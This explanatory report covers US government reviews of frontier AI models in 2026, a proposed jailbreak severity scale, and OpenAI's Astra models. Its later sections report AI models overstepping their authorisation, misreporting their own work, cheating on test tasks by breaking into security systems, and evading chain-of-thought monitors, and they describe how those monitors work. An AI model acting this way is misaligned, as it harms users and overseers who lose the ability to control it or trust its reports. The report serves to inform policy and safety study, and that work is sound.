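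Anthropic published four commitments the same day. It would give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards. It would report significant jailbreaks quickly and share the fixes for testing. It would also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

| Term | State on 30 June | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
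| Vetted American users for Mythos 5 | In place since the approval of 26 June | The government, which approved the organisations |
| New classifier for Fable 5 | Built, and tested by Anthropic and CAISI | CAISI; the public has only Anthropic's summary |
| Detecting and addressing security risks | Promised, with no published standard | The government in part, through its own tests |
| Early access to new models | Promised for future releases | The government, which will know whether it got access |
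| Reports of jailbreaks and malicious activity | Promised | Mainly Anthropic, unless someone else finds the same problem |
| Staff and computing power for joint research | Promised, with no published amount | The government, which receives them |
| A shared industry standard | Promised as a joint effort | Anyone, if the companies publish it |

Only the user restrictions and the classifier were in place before the government approved the models. Some of the promises continued existing practice, since Anthropic had worked with the US government on testing models for nearly two years, and the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. Another round of early access might have made little difference that month unless the parties had agreed on what result would justify a release.

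The reporting promise is the hardest to verify, because the government can't easily know about a jailbreak that Anthropic finds and keeps to itself. The government has some protection because others are also looking for jailbreaks. The warning in June came from Amazon, and Anthropic has since opened a programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws. If an outside researcher later exposed a jailbreak that Anthropic had found but not reported, it would embarrass the company and could give the government grounds to reimpose the controls.

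That threat is more credible than most, because the government had just cut off the models despite the harm to customers. However, the government's right to reconsider if "circumstances change" is so broad that Anthropic could keep every promise and still lose its approval. Anthropic has less reason to keep any particular promise the more the threat depends on officials' judgement.

The published commitments also don't explicitly require Anthropic to submit changes for outside testing when it loosens a filter on an existing model, as it did in August. They cover safeguards for new models and fixes for jailbreaks. Lutnick's condition about protocols might cover such a change, depending on what the two sides agreed.

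### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June neither side had a shared way to say how bad the Amazon finding was. Anthropic proposed one along with its commitments and began to develop it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already offer.
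- Breadth is the number of different attacks that the same technique unlocks.
- Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill and effort someone needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack. One that works on the first try scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily someone could obtain the technique. It is low if finding it takes specialist knowledge and high if the method is already online.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain, since weaker models could do the same work, and low on breadth. The company didn't say how it would score on ease or discoverability.

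The June proposal had no rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule could change which jailbreak ranked as worse. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 4. One jailbreak greatly helps experts but is narrow, difficult and obscure, so it scores 4, 1, 1 and 1. Another offers nothing new but is fairly broad, easy and widely known, so it scores 0, 3, 4 and 4. The second ranks as worse if the scores are added (11 to 7), but the first does if they are multiplied (4 to 0). Multiplication seems more sensible here, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities shouldn't cause much alarm however easy it is. But a regulator unsure of the capability score might not want a single zero to make the total zero.

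The capability criterion builds Anthropic's main objection into the scale. That doesn't make it wrong, and Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, is helping to draft it. But a score relative to existing tools falls whenever a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, so the criterion could lower the industry's standards, much like policy clauses that let a company relax its requirements when a competitor does.

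A score also applies only to a jailbreak that someone has already found. In June, part of the worry was about jailbreaks that nobody had found yet, and a low score for one jailbreak is little evidence about the next. To assess that risk, the government would need other evidence, such as how many hours skilled testers take to find a serious jailbreak.

The proposal did not specify when a government should restrict or withdraw a model. For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic would begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. A shared score could have shortened the argument in June, but the parties would still have had to agree on the score at which a company must withdraw a model.

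### What changed the government's position

The case for verification starts with the government's demand that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic built a fix, CAISI tested it, and Lutnick then announced that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. On this account, officials kept to their position, because Anthropic eventually did what they had asked.

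The treatment of Mythos 5 fits this account less well. Its users already had the model without cybersecurity safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's filters gave them nothing new, and a classifier for Fable 5 couldn't have made Mythos 5 safer. The government may have wanted tighter control over who used it. The approval of 26 June achieved that by limiting access to American organisations, and agreeing on a list of users is closer to bargaining than to testing a safeguard.

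Several of the later terms also went beyond the jailbreak. The government obtained cooperation on future models, which addressed its complaint that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for the new review process. Anthropic got its best products back. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove argues that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of officials switching off its models again, could have hurt those plans. Anthropic also had little to lose by promising work it was already partly doing.

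Politics may have influenced both the order and its end. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Anthropic had sued. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Zvi quotes in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, couldn't tell whether the June order was a legal attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of concern for national security. Pressure to end the suspension would have grown over time whether or not the classifier worked because, as IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out of Claude* reports, investors and technology leaders warned that the suspension gave Chinese competitors time to catch up.

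The most plausible explanation is that the new classifier made approval possible and that bargaining over future releases, under pressure to end the suspension, resolved the remaining issues. Officials spent two weeks on safeguards and restored access in stages, which they would have had less reason to do if the decision had been purely political. They also obtained promises about future models, which would have been less necessary if testing alone had decided the matter. The evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed. CAISI's results for the two sets of safeguards would help, because a large improvement would strengthen the case that testing mattered and a negligible one would weaken it.

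The dispute didn't change Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor. On 12 June the company had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The settlement restored its models without creating such a process. In response to the episode, some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch".

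The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence that hostility to Anthropic doesn't explain everything. During the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed, though it said it didn't want this to become the usual process, and the government imposed no export controls on the model.

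## GPT-5.6 and the US government's review before release

The White House had no finished procedure for reviewing new models when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. President Trump had told officials on 2 June to design one within 60 days. In the meantime, GPT-5.6 went through an improvised review and was released to the public on 9 July. Officials finished the formal procedure by the deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it.

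### Executive Order 14409

Trump's instructions, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describe a review that covers only a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials must build a classified set of tests for these capabilities and choose a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The law firm summary *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (Cooley, 2026) contrasts this approach with the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk using public criteria.

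A developer that takes part can ask whether a model still in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it. It can also help the government choose those partners, who get early access partly to protect critical infrastructure. If a company used all 30 days and then ran a two-week preview with partners, the public would get the model about six weeks after the government did. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last.

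The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But agencies keep their powers under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 ten days after the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to end a review that ran past the thirtieth day.

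Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected to a broader draft of the executive order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials had also argued for weeks about how mandatory the reviews should be. The signed order made them voluntary, but the GPT-5.6 review soon reopened the argument.

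### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 and has renegotiated both, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can be done in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

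These agreements give CAISI access and a chance to advise. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, and no statute lets CAISI block a release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy adds that the government can't force a company to hand over a model under the order unless it invokes something like the Defense Production Act. The order didn't strengthen CAISI's position either, because it gave the main decision to the NSA director and only requires the officials who design the process to consult Commerce. CAISI's findings matter when someone with more power acts on them, and for GPT-5.6 that was mainly Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

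### The request and the warning

Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source quoted in the article said that OpenAI had been discussing the launch with officials since before the order against Anthropic. The source also said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

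OpenAI's tests support the comparison. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that Sol, the strongest of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, so the company's own policy didn't prevent a general release.

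The safeguards were also in place. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse prohibited requests, and classifiers checked its answers as it wrote them. If a classifier flagged a serious case, the answer could pause while a larger model read the conversation. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The government had to decide whether these safeguards were sufficient and which agencies had to agree. It didn't have to rely on a promise, as it partly did with Anthropic.

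The second question seems to have caused trouble. On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it, Axios reports. Tom's Hardware reports that Lutnick called to warn Altman against a public release without the agencies' prior approval. According to Gizmodo, he advised against even the limited launch until other agencies had signed off. If Gizmodo is right, Lutnick objected to a plan that two White House offices had requested. OpenAI had reason to take the warning seriously. Commerce had restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch, although a person close to Anthropic said the government had approved it beforehand, according to Dawn.

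Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, according to The Information. OpenAI gave the same reason in public and said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models. It also said this kind of access process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. On X, Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but said he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters story in TechCentral.

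### Thirteen days of preview

The preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. OpenAI's descriptions differ on how much say the government had over the list. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it merely gave notice. The company gave a fuller account in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), saying that it sent names and the government gave feedback. In his memo to staff, Altman described a veto, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The memo is probably more accurate, because it fits Altman's public complaint.

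During the preview, CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. The administration had cleared a broad release by 8 July, and GPT-5.6 went on general release the next day. In *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026), Altman describes a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent but doesn't say what OpenAI changed.

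It is therefore unclear why the government approved the release. CAISI may have found gaps that OpenAI then closed, in which case testing improved a safeguard and persuaded an objector. But OpenAI had also planned to use the preview to find out where its filters blocked legitimate work, so some of the changes may have loosened the safeguards. Altman also had a reason to be generous to officials whose approval he would need again. Before the preview began, he had hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", and it came after 13 days. This may suggest either that the tests found nothing that took long to fix or that the two sides had more or less agreed on a timetable at the start.

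The delay still put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The Next Web points out that every week in preview gave rivals time to court the business customers OpenAI wanted. Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, so for more than a week Anthropic could again sell its public model while OpenAI couldn't sell its own. Altman told CNBC that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next one to go more smoothly. The review of GPT-5.6 was reasonably quick, but nobody outside it has enough information to judge whether it was fair.

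### How voluntary the review was

OpenAI was legally free to refuse. Cybersecurity Dive stressed that the company was complying with a request, not a legal requirement, and got no answer when it asked OpenAI why it was complying. The review still went well beyond what the order describes.

| Question | Text of the order | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process? | The developer, if it wishes | OpenAI previewed the model; White House offices then asked it to limit the launch |
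| When does the government get access? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners do | Before the preview, with more testing during it |
| Who chooses the early users? | Developer and government together | OpenAI proposed names and the government approved them |
| Does a general release need approval? | No | OpenAI waited for it |

Critics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system without having passed a law. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime", Roytburg and Nolan report. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, had earlier described an informal regime with no consistent rules. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that the review was voluntary "in name only".

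A hypothetical calculation can illustrate how credible such a threat must be to make waiting the better choice. Suppose OpenAI loses 1 unit for each day without a general release, or 13 units over a 13-day wait. If it launches anyway, it risks an 18-day suspension like Anthropic's. Customers would have built on the model by then, so suppose it loses 2 units for each suspended day, or 36 in all. OpenAI does better to wait if it thinks the chance of a suspension is above 13/36, or about 36%. With Lutnick's warning on the record and Anthropic's models still offline, OpenAI could reasonably have put the chance that high. The threshold would be lower if a refusal would also have made officials less cooperative about the next model.

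Some evidence points the other way. The talks between OpenAI and the administration began before anyone had used export controls against an AI model. OpenAI's announcement also gave a safety reason for a phased release, namely that tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But that reason fits poorly with Altman's launch-day statement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that the company had been planning an "open access launch". On balance, the government's request changed what OpenAI did, and OpenAI probably agreed partly because it feared something worse.

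A lawsuit would have been little help. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme with no plausible basis in statute, and the order didn't claim a statutory basis. But Commerce did base its action against Anthropic on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Even a company with a good case could hardly expect to win in less than two weeks.

### The framework that officials finished and kept private

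On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, staff explained the framework to companies at a meeting. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present, although another reporter's source said only a handful were in the room. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), companies that weren't invited didn't learn what the framework contained.

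Some of the contents reached the press anyway. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), Nolan describes a framework for closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) that are state-of-the-art and present national security risks. Her source said it didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly want to review models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. That makes sense for testing safeguards, which an early version may lack, but it leaves the developer little time to make large changes without delaying the launch. A mixed group of officials, rather than one agency, will run the reviews. This might prevent a repeat of June, when approval from one office didn't satisfy another. But if each agency in effect has a veto, a wrong refusal also becomes more likely.

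Another reported provision is ambiguous about whose access it limits. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and "employees would be limited from accessing models." Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff, which would restrict internal use. It could also refer to government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders who might leak or steal a company's model. The document itself could show which reading is right. The difference matters because a review that only governs release can't prevent incidents in internal testing like the Hugging Face attack. The AI Now Institute complained that, from what had leaked, the framework seemed to leave out many of the core concerns about AI safety.

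### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to classify some of this. A realistic test of hacking ability may use unrepaired flaws, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Developers who knew the exact tests could train a model to do well on the safeguards portion, or to score just below the threshold, without making it safer. Hostile states could also use detailed results to decide which model to steal and what to use it for. Around the time of the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, and Gizmodo linked the directive to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

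These reasons apply to the tests and results, but much less to the rules about how long a review can last, who takes part and what happens when the parties disagree. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. When Axios asked about the unclassified parts, the official gave no security reason and said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

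De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay secret. Her model is export control, where the government has for decades kept its assessment methods classified but published simple thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, so that companies could check whether the rules applied to them. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, or an amount of computing power used in training, which earlier proposals set at 10²⁶ operations. She concedes that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a developer can stay just under the threshold or add abilities after the main training run with little extra computing power. She would use it only to decide which models should go on to classified tests.

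She also wants every review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, with written reasons and a way to appeal. If time ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. That rule would have considerably changed OpenAI's position in June, because an agency's silence would have counted as permission.

### What a secret approval is worth to an outsider

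Officials who have seen CAISI's results can judge whether GPT-5.6 was safe enough, but everyone else knows only that the government said yes. How much this should reassure them depends on how often the government says yes to models with bad safeguards.

Suppose an outsider gives a 50% chance that a model's safeguards work. A strict review passes 95% of models with working safeguards and 20% of those without. If she knows the review is strict, a pass should raise her estimate to

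(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 83%

A lax review passes 95% of both kinds, so a pass from it leaves her estimate at 50%. If she can't see the criteria and thinks the review is as likely to be lax as strict, a pass raises her estimate only to 62%. The hypothetical objector who stood to gain 10 from a release and lose 40 from a missing safeguard needed 75% to approve. She would therefore approve after a pass from a review she knew was strict, but not if that review's criteria were secret.

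The government could also close that gap without publishing the tests. De Mooy proposes annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If officials had held back a fifth of the models, an outsider would have some reason to think the review was more than a formality, though she would still have to trust that they held back the right ones. Members of Congress with security clearance could check whether they did.

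Secrecy also prevents outsiders from ruling out favouritism. The Center for American Progress, which is strongly critical of the administration, gives the hypothetical example of officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened. Publishing the list of partners would expose such a choice, which the public could otherwise learn about only from a leak.

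Nolan quotes critics on both sides. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, complained, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, on the opposite side, expected something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Thierer worries that the review will stop too much, while Americans for Responsible Innovation worries that it will stop too little, and neither can tell from the document who is right.

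### Smaller companies and open models

The companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan. Smaller developers worry that they can't plan for a threshold they haven't seen, and that a few large companies are shaping rules that will later bind everyone. The Next Web describes the arrangement as a gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, those whose weights the developer publishes. Some observers think this helps their makers, who are mostly trying to catch up with the leaders and will face one fewer obstacle. Some of the makers disagree, because customers may come to treat a government review as a mark of quality. A bank choosing between two models, for example, might prefer the closed one because officials have tested it. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan that they didn't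 know whether they could submit a model for review.

Excluding open models from the review is hard to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a check before release matters more for open models than for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI could have switched off. Many of the open models that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which have no obvious reason to submit them to the NSA. A voluntary American review can't cover those models, but that doesn't explain why it leaves out American open models too.

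### From August to December

The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress's critique, said basic matters remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. He also asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI tests American models, including Fable 5, so restricting such sharing would remove one of the few outside safety checks whose results sometimes become public.

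The government's dealings with developers before the framework are better documented than its use of the framework. They include the GPT-5.6 review and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber model, which Google said on 21 July it had given the government before release, Forlini reports. When outsiders hear that the government has tested a model released after August, they can't easily tell whether officials applied the framework or negotiated case by case, as they had in June. Without the framework's text, they also can't check whether a review followed the rules.

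Participation in the review remained voluntary through November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one of several bills that would make review compulsory, but in late November Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *United States* that none of the federal proposals had become law. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met companies that had signed a separate voluntary accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are public, unlike the terms of the review before release, so anyone can see whether the companies announce that they have met them.

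## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: OpenAI's restricted release and its refusal to release

On 3 September 2026, two months after the government cleared GPT-5.6, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had classed as Critical in cybersecurity. The model could do great damage in the wrong hands, so OpenAI reserved its most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model sometimes exceeded its instructions and misreported its own work.

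### What the Critical level requires

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

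If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards strong enough for that level. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, a critic noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

OpenAI still hadn't updated the framework when it classed Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, but it had described stricter controls in a series of public posts. The rule doesn't require OpenAI to put the new standards in the framework or express them as numbers, so the company can argue that the posts satisfied the rule. On a stricter reading, a list of controls isn't a standard, because nobody can use it to tell whether a control is good enough. OpenAI would then have had to stop all work on Astra until it had written a standard,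 but it stopped only some of the work.

### What OpenAI stopped in August

OpenAI first halted some of its model work in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Before the attack, the company had monitored its internal coding agents and its main reinforcement-learning runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

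Astra had no part in the attack, but OpenAI soon had a separate concern about it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Without waiting to be sure, it paused any internal work with Astra that lacked a new set of security controls. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the weights, and monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Eleven days later, a significant number of these workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

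The company also set time limits for responding to the monitors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity, and they have to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Fortune noted that a model's chain of thought does not always accurately reflect its motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their chain of thought.

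OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run, for future versions of Astra, took longer to resume because the company first ran smaller experiments to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. It restarted the run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, and said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. It didn't publish a pass mark for the experiments or name anyone outside the company who had confirmed the result.

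A source told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern" among researchers during these weeks (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman told an interviewer OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", while Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary.

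### The evidence that Astra was dangerous

OpenAI based the Critical designation partly on benchmarks and partly on experts' work with the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

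The experts' tests bear more directly on the threshold. Astra built a complete attack on a well-protected browser. Opening a single file let the attack escape the browser and run commands on the computer. Astra also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. In June, Sol had found parts of a browser attack but hadn't assembled them.

Critics of OpenAI had little reason to dispute this finding. A company rarely gains from overstating its product's dangers, and the designation committed OpenAI to safeguards that required time and computing power. The argument was about whether those safeguards were sufficient.

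### The safeguards, and how well OpenAI tested them

OpenAI had to guard against two dangers: a person might misuse Astra, or Astra might cause harm on its own initiative.

To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added classifiers that check conversations, and limited access. The standard version won't even write a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

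OpenAI warned that these measures might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but if the interrupted task came from a customer's own software, it stops.

On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. This comparison may overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that attacking models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. If the 59% comes from prompts of that kind, Sol's score was bound to be low. To reduce a related bias in Astra's favour, OpenAI took half the prompts in the fixed set from an attacker that it hadn't used in training Astra. The tests also left out the classifiers,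 so they measure one layer of protection and give little indication of how often an attacker would get past every layer.

To test for the second danger, OpenAI built a trap based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave each model very hard or impossible hacking tasks that the model could cheat on by breaking into the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

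A score of zero is hard to interpret without the number of tests, which OpenAI left out of its announcement. If a model cheats in none of 100 independent tests, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 tests, the limit falls to about 0.3%. These limits apply only to situations like those in the tests, and only if the model behaves the same way when it detects signs of a test.

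OpenAI accepted part of this criticism. On 9 September, six days after releasing Astra, it revised the system card to explain how the trap related to the model's training and to the attack. It added that the lack of observed failures did not establish reliability in other settings. It also clarified its count of cases in which Astra reasoned about how OpenAI would grade or monitor it. That count covers only written reasoning, so a model that reasoned this way without writing it down would look better than it was.

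That limitation matters because Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI disclosed this on launch day in its *Safety overview* (2026). The monitors didn't notice when Astra did badly on purpose in an evaluation, as testers had told it to, and it sometimes evaded them when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it stressed that the model had evaded monitors mainly because testers instructed it to. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) concluded that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor.

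OpenAI's case for release therefore relied mainly on Astra's good behaviour, with the monitors as a backup. Astra's behaviour had improved on several measures, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI found Astra more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. This fits poorly with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better at staying within its limits.

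Outsiders can check some of these safeguards more easily than others. Anyone with an account can try to make the standard version write an exploit, and success would show that the filter had failed. Outsiders can't test OpenAI's internal monitors or isolated training environments this way, although those protect against the kind of accident that had just happened.

### Who advised and who decided

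Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group advises, management decides, and the board can overrule management. Within management, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and decides whether to accept any remaining risk. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. Management can also act without the group's advice, so the group can't delay a release by withholding it.

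Much less is public about what these people did in September. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient, but did not say what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether the board's committee had asked for changes. The framework lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. People inside OpenAI may therefore know whether the group supported the release, but outsiders know only that management went ahead.

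Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke for the company about GPT-6.1. The press reports attribute the objections to OpenAI's safety researchers and quote Jain's explanation, but none identifies who made the decision. The chief executive could have delegated it to her, or she could have been explaining a decision he made on her team's advice. This matters for judging how much power safety staff have, because only in the first case did they stop the release themselves rather than persuade him to stop it.

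### What was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessor and completed more multi-step tasks without help, according to *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), the Azerbaijani site InfoCity's summary of a Wall Street Journal story. OpenAI had also made progress on what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard.

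The internal tests found that GPT-6.1 sometimes went ahead with work without asking the user's permission, and that it tried to use outside tools and services when doing so could be unsafe. It also misreported what it had and hadn't done more often than the previous version. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

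The first problem is closely related to the improvement in persistence. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a company's database and the agent finds that it lacks the password. A less persistent model would give up, but a persistent one looks for another way in and might ask a colleague or use a password it found in someone else's files. Training that rewards finishing the task makes both more likely, unless it also penalises using the found password. Jain told reporters that OpenAI had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

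False reports make the first problem harder to manage, because a user can't correct an agent if she doesn't know it overstepped.

OpenAI hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. The reports don't say how often the model deceived users, how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra, or what rate would have been acceptable. Without this information, outsiders can't show that OpenAI was too cautious in withholding GPT-6.1 Astra or too lax in releasing GPT-6 Astra.

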